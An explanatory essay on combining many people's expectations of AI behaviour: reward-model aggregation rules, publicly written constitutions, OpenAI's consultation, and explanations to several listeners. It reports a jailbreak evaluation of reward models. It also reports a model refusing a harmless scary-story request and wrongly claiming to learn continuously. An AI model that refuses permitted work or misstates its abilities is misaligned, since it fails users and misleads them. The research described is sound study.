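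Averaging avoids the contradiction. If each yes counts as a probability of 1 and each no as 0, the averages are 67%, 67% and 33%. These are consistent, since two conditions can each be 67% likely and both hold only 33% of the time. As *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) notes, the linear average of coherent probabilities is always coherent. The contradiction appears only when someone rounds the averages to yes or no. The assistant eventually has to round for the decision to post, but not for the two conditions.

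### The vote inside preference learning

When developers train a reward model on many people's comparisons of replies, they already use an aggregation rule, often without deliberately choosing it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that the standard method ranks replies by Borda count, which here is the average probability that people prefer a reply to the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a model that can give any reply any score. Under those conditions, a reward model trained on the 23 colleagues' comparisons would rank silence first, although 13 of them prefer private messages.

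Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe an AI adviser for students applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users each lose 1 unit of benefit from seeing this information, while the other 20% each gain 20 units. Showing it produces an average gain of 3.2 units per user, but four out of five comparisons favour omitting it, so the adviser learns to leave it out. Low-income students who expect a college adviser to mention financial help will be misled.

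The researchers had the reward model estimate a range of scores for each reply, so that it shows where people disagree. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged how helpful replies were and others how harmless. The test used "jailbreaks", prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 13.4% for a version of the new method that judged each reply by a score near the bottom of its range. That version was slightly less accurate at recognising helpful replies (66.2% compared with 68.2%). Judging a reply by its low scores is close to protecting the worst-off observer, and it worked well here because the low scores often reflected real harm.

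Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) survey other consequences of the Borda result in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. The rule favours replies that are broadly acceptable over replies that some people love and others hate, and critics say this makes answers bland. Blandness may be an advantage when a group has conflicting expectations, because an inoffensive reply is also unlikely to surprise anyone.

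The rule's sensitivity to near-duplicates is harder to defend. Suppose the colleagues' assistant can send a private message in the chat app or by email, and everyone slightly prefers the app. With both options on the ballot, private messages in the app win with 47 points and silence gets 35, although nobody's opinion of silence has changed. A language model can write the same answer in dozens of ways, so the number of paraphrases in the training data can affect how it behaves. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to replies that closely resemble others, but designers must first define resemblance.

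A reward model may even rank one reply above another that everybody prefers, because it has to score many replies with the same limited set of parameters. Researchers proved this can happen in a simple class of reward models. According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), they also adapted a voting rule to such models so that a reply everybody prefers always ranks higher.

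### Making the rule explicit

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should openly choose who gives feedback, what form it takes, and which rule aggregates it. They suggest that an AI could hold a simulated vote before each answer. It would generate many candidate replies, predict how a representative sample of people would rate them, and return the winner. A shared assistant could use the members of its own chat as the voters. The members might find the result hard to predict, though, since it would depend on which candidates the model happened to generate and how accurately it predicted each member's ratings.

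*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) makes it easier to use explicit objectives, including objectives other than maximising total benefit. It proves that, for a class of models with linear preferences, maximising total benefit is a linear optimisation problem, which computers can solve efficiently. It illustrates the approach with people's preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot replies and trolley problems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists other methods that make the rule explicit, including MaxMin-RLHF, which protects the worst-off, but describes some of this work as preliminary.

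One method the survey lists, the maximal lottery, handles majority cycles by choosing at random. It gives each option a probability, set so that no single option or other lottery can beat the lottery in an average majority comparison. For the 23 colleagues, it gives private messages a 64% chance, public corrections 27% and silence 9%. When one option beats every other by majority vote, the lottery always picks it.

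Halpern and colleagues report a strong argument for maximal lotteries. A rule that uses only comparisons between options can't always find the one with the greatest total benefit. Under the usual model of how people choose, and when their choices are fairly decisive, maximal lotteries have the smallest worst-case loss that any rule can guarantee from one comparison per person. The worst case for standard reward learning is at least about twice as bad. But an assistant that followed the lottery would handle the same mistake differently on different days, and even a colleague who knew the exact probabilities couldn't tell what it would do next.

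Preference cycles may be common in large training sets. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result that cycles become almost certain as the number of annotators grows, if preferences are general enough. This result doesn't imply that cycles are common in small groups with similar tastes, such as three friends.

### When the compromise suits nobody

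A compromise can seem to defeat the aim of behaving as people expect. In the corridor, two of the rules make the robot wait, although both observers thought it would probably do something else. Going left would at least have matched one observer's expectation.

Still, waiting is a better compromise than driving down the middle, which averages the two routes instead of the probabilities. Neither linear nor logarithmic pooling gives any weight to an act that everyone considers impossible. Both observers thought the robot might wait, and B considered waiting four times as likely as going left. Waiting replaces one large surprise with two moderate ones. This is worthwhile when large surprises cause collisions, but not when the choice is only between a long answer and a short one.

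In approval voting, each person names every act she would accept, and the act with the most approvals wins. This can work well when people are flexible, as they were about the timing of messages in the PITCH conversations. In the corridor, the robot would have to guess what each person accepts. If it counts an act as approved when its probability is at least 0.15, waiting gets two approvals and each side gets one. If it raises that threshold to 0.25, waiting gets none and the two sides tie.

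Approval voting makes an AI less predictable when several acts are acceptable to everyone. If everyone in a group accepts a message at any turn from 8 to 20, they know only roughly when it will arrive. A fixed tie-breaking rule, such as always choosing the earliest turn, solves this once people know the rule. But a new member who accepts fewer turns can still change the AI's behaviour without the others knowing why. Members can also gain influence by approving only their favourite option.

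Protecting the most surprised observer prevents extreme surprises, but lets one person determine what the robot does in front of everyone else. Suppose ten people share A's expectations and one shares B's. Both pooling rules, with equal weights, now choose left. The rule that protects the most surprised person still makes the robot wait, so ten people see something they thought only 20% likely. They can't predict that the robot will wait unless they know that the eleventh person is there and what she expects. The same problem affects planners that combine observers' scores for a path.

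An assistant can sometimes offer several options instead of blending them. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to do this when summarising public opinion. A language model predicts how well any statement would represent each person and writes new statements that suit particular groups. The process then selects a short list and assigns roughly equal numbers of people to each statement. If the model's answers are accurate, the list meets a fairness condition. Suppose the list has five statements, and a single statement could represent every member of some group, making up a fifth of the participants, to a certain degree. Then at least one member of that group must have an assigned statement that represents them at least that well.

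The researchers used 100 Americans' views on abortion policy to produce five statements, then surveyed another 100 people. In the second group, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. But language models make mistakes, and a sequel with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), proves limits on what any such process can guarantee when the model's answers are inexact.

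A shared assistant could use a similar method to offer three holiday plans instead of one that everyone finds dull. People would soon learn to expect a list, but they would still have to choose from it. A robot passing someone in a corridor can't offer a list, because it has to choose one path itself.

Taking turns gives each person what she wants some of the time. Fickinger, Zhuang and their co-authors describe a related arrangement in which a robot hands control to one person at a time. It carries out her choice only if she hasn't chosen that action before, which encourages people to reveal more than their favourites. Turns suit repeated choices, such as whose music a home assistant plays, where a fair share over a month matters more than any one evening.

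Taking turns works less well for conventions. If the robot alternated between left and right, and A and B kept their original expectations, each would have an average surprise of 1.64, compared with 1.61 if it always waited. Each would also have a large surprise in half of the encounters, which waiting avoids. People who learned the schedule could predict the robot perfectly, but they could do the same if it always kept left. A visitor who met it only once could not know whose turn it was.

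## Writing a common rule and making it known

A developer can choose one rule for how an AI acts, publish it and get people to learn it, instead of looking for an act that suits everyone's existing expectations. Traffic law does this when it requires every driver in a country to keep to the same side of the road. People have to learn the rule because a robot that always keeps left is predictable only to those who know that it does.

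A common rule is easy to choose when any rule will do, as when people decide which side of a corridor to walk on. The choice is harder when people care which rule is chosen, and two AI companies have asked the public for help with it.

### Writing a constitution by vote

Anthropic trains its models partly with a method called Constitutional AI. Developers write a list of principles, the "constitution", and a model learns to favour whichever of two answers fits the principles better. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate such a list more easily than the opaque choices of paid raters.

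*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) let members of the public supply the list. The researchers, from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, recruited 1,002 American adults, representative in age, gender, income and geography. Participants cast 38,252 votes on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own statements after 30 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and requests that a constitution can't fulfil, 275 statements remained.

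Software then sorted the participants by their voting patterns into two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. Each statement received a score:

group-aware consensus = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

Like logarithmic pooling, this formula penalises any statement that one group strongly rejects. It also gives both groups equal weight, whatever their size. Suppose 98% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one support a statement. About 85% of all participants then support it, but it scores 0.59. A statement with 74% support in the larger group and 98% in the smaller has slightly less support overall, about 82%, but scores 0.73.

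The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so a statement passed only if at least 72% of each group agreed with it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* still calls the process a kind of majority rule. This description is fair because the formula stops either group from outvoting the other but doesn't protect a small minority spread across both.

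Participants agreed about most things, and the median statement scored 0.70. The groups divided over two statements: that an AI should put the common good above individual rights, and that it should put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare. The researchers had written both as examples to start the voting. Neither passed, so the constitution leaves both out, just as Kulkarni's observer model left out the questions that split drivers.

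The final constitution had 75 principles, and about half of its ideas also appeared in Anthropic's constitution. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested and did about as well in language and mathematics. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model answered no and explained why, while the other model declined to give a view.

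Some of the results might have surprised the people who voted. The public's constitution favours the response that is "least scary", and the model trained on it refused a user's request for a scary story. Another principle favours responses that show learning from mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the model replied that it was designed to learn continuously, which could mislead a user into expecting it to remember her corrections.

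The constitution also doesn't rank its principles. One favours going along with the conversation "without filter", while another rules out advice on breaking the law. Huang and her co-authors left such trade-offs to the model. They acknowledge that people may agree on a principle but not on how to apply it. They had no direct measure of how closely the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet studied how closely such models follow specific principles.

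### A consultation in 19 countries

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) started from a rule the company had already written, its Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries judged how OpenAI's models should behave by ranking four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 contentious prompts and explaining each ranking. They did not read the Model Spec itself. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

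A language model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate how much of the agreement is due to the Spec's text, because the model had previously been trained on data about human preferences, and some of the agreement could come from that training.

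OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec in two ways. A researcher read the responses and suggested changes. Separately, a reasoning model suggested changes and kept those that brought the Spec's rankings closer to the participants'. Only the researcher noticed that people wanted the AI to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, but reading every response by hand would be impractical with many more participants.

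OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals against safety policy and risks that participants hadn't considered, such as large-scale political manipulation. The company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. The analysis focused on preferences that the whole crowd shared and left their disagreements to later work, so it doesn't show where countries were divided.

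That later work began to appear in January 2026 with *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which used criteria that the same participants had written and rated for each prompt. One version of the dataset keeps all the usable criteria, including those that conflict. The other usually keeps four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. For a question about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, the full list includes both presenting arguments on each side and taking a clear, one-sided stance. The short list keeps only the balanced approach, leaving out the preference of people who wanted a verdict. The researchers acknowledge that the short lists often reflect the dominant views in their sample.

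They then asked 982 people, some of them new, to rank fresh answers. When the criteria favoured one answer over another, an individual participant agreed a little over 60% of the time. The criteria matched the group's combined ranking in about 75% of comparisons. A common rule can therefore describe a group's average preference fairly well but still be a poor guide to what any one member wants.

A consultation can also make people look more united than they are. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, which presents 233,319 comparisons by people in five countries, finds that models' candidate answers are often too alike to reveal differences in values. If all four answers to a political question are cautious, someone who wants a blunt one can't show that preference. OpenAI partly avoided this problem by having a model write answers from several points of view.

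### Rules that people can use

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company publishes the Spec partly to give people a public reference point for understanding and criticising its approach. But people can understand a rule without being able to predict what an AI following it will do.

Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, argue that people can predict an algorithm only if it meets three conditions:

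- **Available:** the idea behind it comes easily to mind. (This doesn't mean that anyone has published it.)
- **Compact:** people can think of it as a single idea.
- **Aligned:** people and the algorithm apply the idea in the same way.

The researchers tested this with 1,250 Americans and 25 algorithms for ranking political posts on social media. Participants were not told the ranking rule. Each saw a feed that one algorithm had ranked, practised with feedback, and then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher.

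| | Algorithms that met all three conditions | All other algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions (guessing gives 50%) | 85% | 54% |
| Participants whose idea of the rule largely or completely matched it | 61% | Under 1% |

The technical complexity of a feed's ranking had little effect on how well people understood it. They did well when a large language model ranked posts by writing quality, but poorly when the feed simply counted first-person pronouns, because few thought to look for pronouns. Many fell back on familiar explanations. For example, 44% believed that likes, views and other signs of engagement affected the ranking when they did not.

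Participants who had worked out the rule exactly were right 97.5% of the time, so the main difficulty was finding the rule rather than applying it. This suggests that publishing a rule could help, because a reader who knows that a feed counts pronouns can count them too. Popowski and colleagues didn't test this, though, and publishing a rule can't make it compact or ensure that everyone interprets it the same way.

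Long behavioural documents have trouble with both. People using a chatbot are unlikely to keep 75 principles in mind, and the public's constitution gives no weights for combining them. It also favours the "most friendly" and "most acceptable" responses, and people differ over what those words mean. Popowski and her co-authors give "polite" and "funny" as examples of concepts that people disagree about in this way. Their participants were all native English speakers in the United States, and people from a mixture of cultures would probably disagree more.

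A developer could keep the long document for training and give people a short rule for the situation they are in. An assistant joining a group chat, for example, might post that it speaks only when someone uses its name. Every member can remember that and check whether it is true. But a short rule can mislead people if it leaves out exceptions. If the full document also tells the assistant to speak up in an emergency, the assistant will break its posted rule when people are paying the most attention.

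Not everyone in a group will work out a rule, even a good one. If each person independently had a 61% chance of doing so, two people would both succeed only 37% of the time.

### One explanation for everyone, or one each

People who know an AI's rule can still fail to predict its actions if they are wrong about the facts. Two colleagues may know that a robot always takes the shortest open route but disagree about which doors are locked. The AI then has to correct their beliefs, which is the aim of model reconciliation.

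In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues objected that earlier systems explained plans only in terms of the machine's own model, which doesn't help a listener who believes something different. Their robot looks for the smallest set of corrections to the listener's beliefs that would make her see its plan as the best one.

*Handling Model Uncertainty and Multiplicity in Explanations via Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) extends the approach to several listeners. In its example, a robot in a damaged building has to collect tools from a teammate inside and then survey a room, while a commander follows its progress from outside. Both people are wrong about which passages are open.

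| Correction | Commander needs it | Teammate needs it |
|---|---|---|
| The first passage is blocked | Yes | Yes |
| The second passage is open | Yes | Yes |
| The third passage is open | No, already knows | Yes |

If the robot explains itself to each person separately, it sends two corrections to the commander and three to the teammate, five in all. If it gives both the same explanation, it sends only three, but the commander hears one she doesn't need. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that unnecessary information can annoy people and may reduce their trust in the robot.

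To find a common explanation, the planner combines everyone's beliefs into two pictures of the building: an optimistic one, where a passage is open if anybody thinks it is, and a pessimistic one, where it is open only if everybody thinks so. The planner adds corrections to both until the robot's plan is possible in the pessimistic picture and no better plan exists in the optimistic one. The plan must then be the best one in every listener's picture. Such an explanation always exists, because the robot can correct every difference if necessary.

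This can also save computing time. With 16 possible sets of beliefs, the planner took 292 seconds to find one explanation that covered them all, and 936 seconds to find a separate explanation for each. With only two sets, finding a single explanation saved no time.

The stronger argument for a common explanation is that separate ones may be inconsistent. People who work together rely on a shared picture of the situation, and team members who have each heard a different account may become confused and lose trust. With a common explanation, the commander also knows what the teammate has heard. Separate explanations make more sense when the listeners don't need to coordinate and when most of what one needs to hear would be irrelevant to the others.

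The robot can also leave out unnecessary corrections by first asking people what they know. Sometimes a listener's mistakes happen to make its plan look right, so it can say less. Sreedharan and his co-authors acknowledge that this could count as lying by omission. The uncorrected mistake may also make the robot's next plan look wrong.

### People who don't know the rule

All of this assumes the AI can reach its observers, but bystanders rarely read a developer's documents. If 60% of the people in a building know a robot's rule, and four of them meet it in a corridor, the chance that all four know the rule is about 13%.

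A rule that only some people know can create new conflicts. Suppose a hospital where people usually pass on the left puts up a notice that its robots keep right. A nurse who has read it moves to her right as a robot approaches. A visitor coming the other way hasn't read it and keeps to his left, which is the same side of the corridor, so they end up in each other's way. Without the notice, both would have kept left and passed without trouble.

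The robots would do better to follow the local habit, because people who don't know the rule would then guess correctly. Rules that fit existing habits need the least teaching, but they tend to favour the majority, because people with different habits have to do all the adapting. This is a small burden if they only have to switch sides in a corridor, but a larger one if the rule is about how bluntly an assistant may correct them in front of their colleagues.

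The public consultations had a similar bias. Huang and colleagues screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, after pilot tests without this filter had produced poor data. People who don't follow news about AI are probably also the least likely to read a published rule, so the people a chatbot is most likely to surprise had no say in writing the constitution.

A standard shared by many manufacturers would help bystanders more than a separate document from each. Someone who had learned how one delivery robot passes people would know how the next one does, without recognising the brand. But a standard is slow to change, and may lock in an early choice before anyone has tested it on a mixed crowd.

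### Predictable but unwelcome

People can know a rule without accepting it, as with the robot that vacuums at night. People in Popowski's experiment could predict a feed that put the most toxic posts first, but being able to predict a feed is no reason to want it. Someone whose proposal OpenAI rejected may know exactly what ChatGPT will refuse to write and still think the refusal is wrong. Publishing the rule at least gives them a definite text to argue against, and OpenAI has changed the Spec in response to criticism.

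### When the rule changes

Even a welcome change makes some of what people have learned out of date. Popowski and her co-authors didn't change their algorithms during the study, so their results don't show how well people adapt. But the 97.5% figure suggests how much harm a change could do. If an update reversed the ranking, people who kept applying the old rule would be right only 2.5% of the time, far worse than guessing. Waymo's change of driving style similarly surprised people who had learned to expect caution.

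Behaviour can also change while the published rule stays the same, because models apply it differently. Hitzig and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-5 on a parent's request for help talking to a child about their beliefs on being gay. One version's answer met all four of the crowd's main criteria, and the other's met only two. A user whose app switched versions could notice the difference but could not have predicted it from the Spec.

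Developers can limit the damage by announcing changes in advance and keeping some behaviors fixed. A robot's maker can improve its route planning every week without surprising anyone much, provided the robot still passes people on the same side. If the side has to change, all the robots in the building should switch on the same day, with notices posted where people will meet the robots. A gradual rollout, which engineers often prefer because it limits the effects of a bug, would leave people facing identical-looking robots that keep to opposite sides.
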